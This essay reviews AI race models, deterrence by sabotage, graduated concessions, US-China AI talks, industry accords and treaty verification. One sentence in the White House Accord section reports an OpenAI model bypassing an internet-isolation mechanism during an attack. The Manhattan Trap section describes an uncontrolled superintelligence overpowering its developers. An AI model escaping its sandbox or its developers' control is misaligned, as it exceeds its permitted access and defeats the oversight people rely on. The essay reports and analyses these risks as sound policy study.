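Richardson's equations leave out accidents. In a 2011 outline, Shulman and Armstrong argued that accidents would matter much more in a race for advanced AI than they had in the nuclear race, because developing the technology might itself cause a catastrophe. They also thought the winner could gain a larger advantage. If AI systems began to speed up research, a few months' delay might leave a country many generations of technology behind, and a nuclear arsenal might no longer protect it.

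*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

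A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At enmity 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the top team has a lead of Δ over the next. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If the second team accepts second place, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s. It will accept second place as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, the lead divided by enmity, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

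With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but its payoff would be slightly below 0.3. It gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by staying behind. A leader whose lead is larger than its rival's enmity can be completely safe. This is one reason some strategists want their own country to get far ahead, though the attempt may provoke the rival.

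Surprisingly, teams in the model can be more dangerous when they know more. For two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

A team that knows nothing about its own or its rival's capability must choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. Cutting corners would help it only in the few cases where the race is close, but would add risk in all the cases where it was going to win anyway. A team that knows only its own capability can save its risk-taking for when it is weak. This still leaves some protection, because a reckless team wins only if the other team is weak too. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close, however capable they both are.

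However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows even its own capability, but this is hard to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that state, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. AI companies now compare their models on public tests, so they have a much better idea of where they stand.

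Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied how information about rivals' progress affects risk when states race to use a dangerous military technology. They found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but that a race becomes more dangerous when they learn it is close. Whether a government should want its rival's progress to be public therefore depends partly on how close the race is.

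We have some evidence that real people behave like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

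The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In further exploratory analysis, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These exploratory findings need to be tested on new data. The game also left out the most important feature of an AI catastrophe, harm to others, because each player's recklessness could hurt only that player.

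### When everyone would share the disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a disaster that would kill both rivals may not make them careful. In his model, two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do human intellectual work in general. The winner takes nearly everything, but if the AI is unsafe, both states suffer the same loss.

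Suppose that deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 60, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and a disaster would do 100 in harm to each state. A state that deploys first can expect half of 60, minus half of 100, minus 10, which comes to −30. If it lets its rival go first, it gets no prize and can expect −50. Deploying is better by 20, even though the state expects a loss. If the disaster would do 1,000 in harm, the state can expect −480 from deploying and −500 from waiting, so deploying is still better by 20. The size of the disaster doesn't change the difference because the state faces the same risk whichever side deploys. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the possible disaster gets worse.

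Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. If a state thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, and a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, then going first lowers its expected loss by 100. Both sides can believe that the other's AI is less safe, though at least one of them must be wrong. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of several AI companies, who say that they must lead because others would be less careful.

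Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, which the model treats as completely safe. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win gives the winner 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C. The result also depends on the gap in capability between the states and on how uncertain the technology is.

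Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (0.1 on their scale). If a catastrophe is four times as bad as victory is good, their formulas give these payoffs to the state choosing the row:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| State races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Each state does best by pausing if its rival pauses and racing if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, because both states prefer a mutual pause but neither wants to pause alone. For equal states, it arises when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9.

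When C is below 1.6, the states are in a world called Preemption, where each races whatever the other does. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each fears catastrophe enough to pause even if the other keeps racing. The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one state is stronger than the other. For example, if C is 3 and one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both moved at the same pace, the stronger state pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker one races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Reducing the winner's advantage, W, makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause between equal states is stable once C reaches about 0.8.

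Tan's pessimism comes mainly from his assumption about what happens when a state waits. He assumes that the rival will then deploy an AI that is just as likely to cause a disaster, so waiting protects nobody. His assumption that the winner takes all matters less, since a mutual pause can be stable in the moratorium model even when W is 1. In that model, a state that pauses may be joined by its rival, and if it isn't, it still has some chance of winning safely. Its choice changes the probability of disaster, so the size of the disaster affects its decision. Tan makes a similar distinction when he says that his model applies to a race already under way, not to the earlier period when rivals can still decide whether to have one.

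This leads to different predictions about what would follow a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan expects the race to continue, because the prize would be as large as before. Roussel and colleagues think the outcome depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be, so a frightening accident could move them from Preemption to Trust. As evidence that governments are already growing more worried, they cite opinion polls and two events from 2023, the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which weakens the evidence.

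Both models also leave out how a race unfolds over time, as rivals watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed whenever they like while safety research advances at a steady rate. A company that gets ahead of the safety research exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both companies race, and if it is high enough, always racing at full speed is no longer a stable outcome. In between, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one example, a leader does only about 1.5% worse by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, but that is enough to make it race.

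Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their best models for a while, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. This seems to contradict the 2013 model's finding that ignorance is safest, but the teams in that model choose their safety level once and can never react, so they can learn only how close the race is. When the race continues, each side can also use information to check that the other is keeping its word. Real rivals react to each other, so the case for openness seems stronger to me than the case for secrecy, except perhaps in the last weeks of a close race.

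Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much a race affects the speed and danger of AI development. In his main example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. A shared limit on the computing power they use for research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence that the danger is this high.

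Gan argues that companies hurry because each ignores the part of the risk that falls on the others and each wants the commercial prize for coming first. He attributes about 65% of the extra risk to the contest for the prize if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Two races against rivals who were far behind

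In all these models, the rivals know at least roughly what kind of race they are in, but real governments have sometimes been badly wrong about this.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build atomic bombs. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom the previous December and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, had stayed in Germany. The United States spent about two billion dollars on the Manhattan Project and employed more than 100,000 people at its height. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. German physicists continued a small reactor project and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

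In late 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. In the 2013 model, a leader who discovers such a large lead can take full safety precautions and still win. The Americans did not slow down, and hardly anyone besides the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. In Richardson's terms, the United States no longer had reason to react to its rival, but its own ambitions were enough to keep the project going.

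The missile gap began with a similar mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which stood to operate many of the American missiles built in response, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, helped by photographs from new spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

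Better information corrected the mistake, but the race continued. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a build-up that the earlier fear of a Soviet lead had helped to justify. Khrushchev could no longer bluff, and in 1962 he put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, as American politicians had feared in 1960.

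Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals instead. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would probably test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but it did so in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. These cases also tell us little about how leaders would behave if developing a weapon might kill everyone. As Shulman and Armstrong point out, the fear of igniting the atmosphere had faded before the first test, so nobody had to decide whether a decisive weapon was worth a serious risk of extinction.

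### Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

American AI companies are plainly racing one another, but it is less clear that the American and Chinese governments are racing to build superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who are critics of the race story, collect much of the evidence on both sides in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

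The evidence of an AI race is strongest for the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the race", and the president has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" People who believe China is racing too point to Eddie Wu, the head of the technology company Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But Alibaba's plans are not necessarily the Chinese government's.

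Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes regulation would help China. Rendall and colleagues also note that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful AI chips under certain conditions, which a government determined to win above all else would probably not do.

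The public evidence favours the critics, but a secret Chinese programme would leave little public evidence, and the Soviet bomb surprised the Americans. Rendall and colleagues accept that China may start to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing. They also warn that if either country thought the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might risk a war, particularly over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. When American officials announce a race in order to win funding or defeat a regulation, Chinese officials hear them too and have to decide whether to believe them.

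## Slowing a race without a treaty

Rivals in a race may not have the years it can take to negotiate a treaty. They could still avoid disaster if one got far enough ahead to be careful without losing its lead, if each side threatened to wreck the other's project, or if they took turns making limited concessions.

### A lead big enough to spend on safety

In the 2013 model of teams racing to build AI, a leader far enough in front can take every precaution and still win. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to countries. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he wanted the United States and its allies to get there first, far enough ahead to have time to make the system safe.

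*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) describes how some American policymakers want to extend their country's lead in AI before they negotiate with China. By some estimates, American AI companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The policymakers want to stretch this to as much as two years, mainly by closing loopholes in the controls on chip exports. China makes only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States and gets most of what it uses from American chips, which it smuggles in or uses remotely. If the American lead grew, Chinese leaders might accept a deal soon to avoid a worse one later. Mahmood objects that past nuclear agreements were mostly between equals. He makes an exception for a country that accepts a disadvantage because it has concluded that it can't win, but that is the conclusion the policymakers hope China will reach.

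In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the country in the lead.

War between great powers is the danger that would come soonest. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. They might hope to keep such an attack limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, none of them promising:

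- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing.
- The United States might hide its progress, but data centres, electricity use and the movements of researchers are hard to conceal.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

Good security would stop Chinese spies from stealing the model and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

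The leader could also lose control of its own system. Gradual progress probably wouldn't overturn the military balance, because rivals could keep up or intervene. A decisive advantage would require a sudden leap, perhaps from AI systems that speed up AI research. Engineers would then have the least time to develop new methods of control, and if they made a mistake, the uncontrolled system would be stronger than any army.

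Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to damage liberal democracy. The few officials or executives who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A project that moves quickly and in secret also gives legislators and the public little chance to decide who will control the result. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of a race, that it would protect democracy from Chinese authoritarianism.

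This is a strong argument against expecting a sudden and decisive victory. It applies less to a lead built slowly in chips and ordinary civilian AI. A rival has less reason to attack that kind of lead, but it also gives the leader less power to dictate terms.

Any leader also has to be willing to use its lead to slow down, which the Manhattan Project did not do when the Americans learned how far behind Germany was. A national lead may do little to make companies willing to slow down. If an American company is a year ahead of its Chinese competitors but only a few weeks ahead of another American company, it still has a reason to hurry.

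### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to restrain the race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

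Each state first has to detect dangerous projects, through spying or agreed inspections. It also has to make its readiness to attack them widely known, because a secret threat deters nobody. Finally, rivals need a shared understanding of how a confrontation would escalate, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of such an escalation ladder:

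1. Spies read developers' messages and watch their staff and buildings.
2. Agents secretly steal the model, spoil its training or make its chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Armed forces physically attack the data centres or power stations.
5. The state attacks many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

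They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but still recommend building large data centres far from cities. They also want states to agree not to fortify these data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason, so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Burying a giant data centre would be slow and expensive in any case, taking perhaps three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

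Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this standoff already exists by default, but it depends on each rival seeing what the other is building. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a dangerous model. A better algorithm might not be visible from outside. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks breakthroughs could come within months as existing models help create their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules, though they admit the idea is speculative.

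It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Everyone can tell when a country has used a nuclear weapon, but under MAIM a government has to attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone and whose abilities are rising gradually. A government that acts early may start a conflict over a harmless product, but if it waits, the rival may already have copied the finished model to other sites.

Training runs are unpredictable even without interference. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover, but it also means that a government may blame a rival for an accident or fail to notice a warning. Saboteurs who corrupt a model's training might damage its safeguards along with its abilities.

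There is little evidence on whether the threat would work. Mahmood reports that Ukrainian drones have badly damaged three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex. These attacks show that data centres are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence about deterrence because Russia and Ukraine were already at war. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Iran repaired its programme and went on enriching uranium, so sabotage may only delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades either, and hope that states will accept inspections because they fear sabotage.

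### Osgood's graduated concessions

Hendrycks and colleagues consider reciprocal restraint implausible, because armies want the very abilities that make AI dangerous. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. In their illustrative example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be at least one in two. Rivals can therefore improve their prospects by giving each other reasons to expect restraint, even if neither can be certain of it.

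The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a way to do this during the Cold War. His 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it is beginning a series of steps to reduce tension. It then takes a small step that the rival can easily see, at a time stated in advance, and invites a response without demanding one. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival stays suspicious, the first side tries a few more small steps. If the rival takes advantage, the first side does just enough to cancel the gain and then resumes its offers.

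Throughout this process, the first side keeps enough weapons to deter an attack, so no single step can ruin that side. Osgood wanted one side to act before reaching a bargain because two suspicious rivals can otherwise wait for each other forever.

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet government stopped jamming Voice of America's broadcasts. On 20 June the two countries agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

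Kennedy gave up little by forgoing atmospheric tests, since neither country had tested in the atmosphere for several months and both could continue underground. The Cuban missile crisis, eight months earlier, had also given both leaders a strong reason to reduce tension. An earlier pause had ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. But each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests, so Kennedy would have known quickly if the Soviet Union had started again.

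On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence, whatever the Soviet Union did. The United States then destroyed its stocks. His advisers saw little military use for germs in a country with nuclear weapons, and didn't want to encourage other countries to develop a cheap alternative. The Soviet Union stopped insisting on negotiating about chemical and biological weapons together, and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but secretly continued its own weapons programme. Nixon's decision helped to produce the treaty, but he had no reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union had followed his example.

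The largest exchange began on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who would control the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar measures and a one-year pause in nuclear tests. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises for Russia in January 1992, and that year the United States Congress imposed a pause on American tests.

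These initiatives covered thousands of weapons and took days to announce, whereas the two governments had spent about nine years negotiating their first treaty to reduce long-range forces. But neither side had a right to inspect the other's cuts. American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep some of its promises, and analysts believe Russia still has more than a thousand short-range nuclear weapons.

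These successes are easy to overstate. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, the United States kept testing, and he resumed them after about 18 months. In 1963, 1969 and 1991, American presidents gave up things they did not value very highly. This suggests that restraint is a good way to get rid of weapons both sides could do without, but it might not persuade either side to give up a weapon that could win a war.

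AI also lacks the safety net that Osgood assumed. A country that paused too long while its rival raced to superintelligence might be unable to recover. Early steps would therefore have to be small and visible, such as admitting foreign inspectors to one data centre or delaying one training run by a month.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a discussion between the two governments in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting restrictions. When President Xi visited the White House that month, he urged safeguards on AI, while Trump resisted curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026).

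The United States and China each published an account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both. The two governments agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The wording of the accounts is almost identical, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. A channel could help if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel does not require either country to develop AI more slowly.

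Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips, whereas Osgood would have prepared for it with a conciliatory step.

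The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the most specific promise, an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its own account, which Thorbecke quotes, China said more generally that AI should be "always under human control".

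Bessent's wording also leaves room for dispute. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be hard to check, because an observer who sees a drone strike can't tell whether a person approved it. Still, neither country would lose much by putting the promise in writing, and that would at least give their next dialogue something definite to discuss.

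### The White House Accord

American companies made promises of their own between the two summits. On 29 September 2026 leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, it recommends that each company:

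- monitor what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check their alignment and block cyberattacks,
- put a dedicated team in charge of these controls,
- hire an outside auditor to verify that they work,
- and have an independent committee of its board oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

Deutscher notes that several of the companies' practices already matched these recommendations, and that such controls sometimes fail. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet.

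The accord has no legal force and did not name any auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. Reuters reported in December that the companies had since agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. If all six comply, no company will fall behind the others by paying for these precautions. But the accord does not limit how fast they may develop AI or how capable it may become. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

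Mahmood's main complaint is that the accord leaves out military AI. It covers some of the ways a model might help someone launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, but not autonomous drones or what an army does with a model it has bought. A company's auditor would have little authority over an army anyway. But rival governments race partly because they fear each other's military AI, and an agreement that excludes it gives China no reason to slow down.

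### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if an independent judge decides when a company may proceed, but about right if each company decides for itself.

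A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. Models learn to predict these fragments in the first stage of training, called pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not pass a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough to meet a definite standard.

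Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with the company's figures and three objections. Each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores. Companies can also game the measure. And it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for high-scoring answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic prefers to use several measures and to put outside evaluators inside the companies.

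Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but rivals need some agreed measure to stop at the same point. Companies could solve part of the problem by letting an outside evaluator test all their models on the same hidden text. A reliable measure might also help governments decide which projects are dangerous enough to justify the threats that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

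The exchange slightly resembles Osgood's pattern, since OpenAI published its scores and Anthropic followed within two weeks. OpenAI says it has also made a larger concession. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost". But their proposal names no outsider who would check such a pause, so competitors have to trust OpenAI's account. Pachocki warns that a company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to one that doesn't, and he wants companies abroad to take part as well. American companies can't secure foreign participation by agreeing among themselves, and competition law may make even their own agreement difficult without the government's approval.

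## Treaties and how compliance is checked

Neither side can check the promises about AI that Trump and Xi exchanged in 2026, and nothing happens to a leader who breaks one. Under a treaty, each state can agree to hold back only as long as the others do. A treaty can also let rivals check that the restraint is real, because states that sign often admit inspectors they would otherwise turn away. And it can set penalties for cheating, such as sanctions or the loss of membership benefits.

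When two rival states would both like to stop, being able to see what the other is doing may be enough. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. With the payoffs in their example, a state does better by pausing if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that its rival will pause too. Inspectors can make each state more confident of this without changing what either wants. If each state would rather race whatever its rival does, inspectors alone won't hold them back, and a penalty or reward is needed.

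### The steps of verification

Verification usually begins with a declaration, in which each state lists the things the treaty limits and where they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects many precedents for its draft treaty on AI. One is the 1991 treaty START I. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations and site diagrams of their long-range nuclear weapons, so even one missile at an undeclared location was evidence of cheating.

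Monitoring then goes on all the time, often from a distance. Satellites photograph missile bases, and a worldwide network of sensors listens for nuclear explosions. Inspectors visit sites to check what satellites can't photograph. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned their medium-range missiles in 1987, American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how they X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

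*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two arrangements for judging evidence of compliance. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. In the other, used in arms control treaties between rivals, each party judges for itself whether the other is complying.

Penalizing violations is often the weakest step in enforcing a treaty. When the United States concluded that Russia had broken the 1987 missile treaty, its main remedy was to leave, which it did in 2019. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite United Nations sanctions.

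### The biological and chemical conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. It has been in force since 1975 and has 190 members, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. A small support unit in Geneva serves it on just over $2.1 million a year, a figure from the United Nations booklet *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). Members are meant to exchange yearly reports about their laboratories, but many send none, and nobody checks the reports that are sent.

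A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto an investigation. The Council has never carried one out, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains. Russia sought an investigation of laboratories in Ukraine in 2022, but only China voted with it. The worst known violation of the treaty was the Soviet Union's enormous secret biological weapons programme.

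Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the talks collapsed in 2001. The latest attempt is a working group that must agree on a report by consensus. By the end of its August 2026 session, members had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States had raised questions about making verification legally binding, and Iran and Russia had objected to other parts in recent sessions. The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. If adopted, the report would set up more talks about verification rather than create an inspectorate.

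The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has roughly 500 staff and, according to Just Peace The Hague's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, 193 member states. Eight members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, reports that they have destroyed all of it. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last item, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023.

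Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cheated anyway. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. International investigators later concluded that its air force had since dropped sarin and chlorine on Syrian towns. In 2018 the OPCW confirmed that a nerve agent had poisoned a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Russia had announced the year before that it had destroyed the last of its declared stocks.

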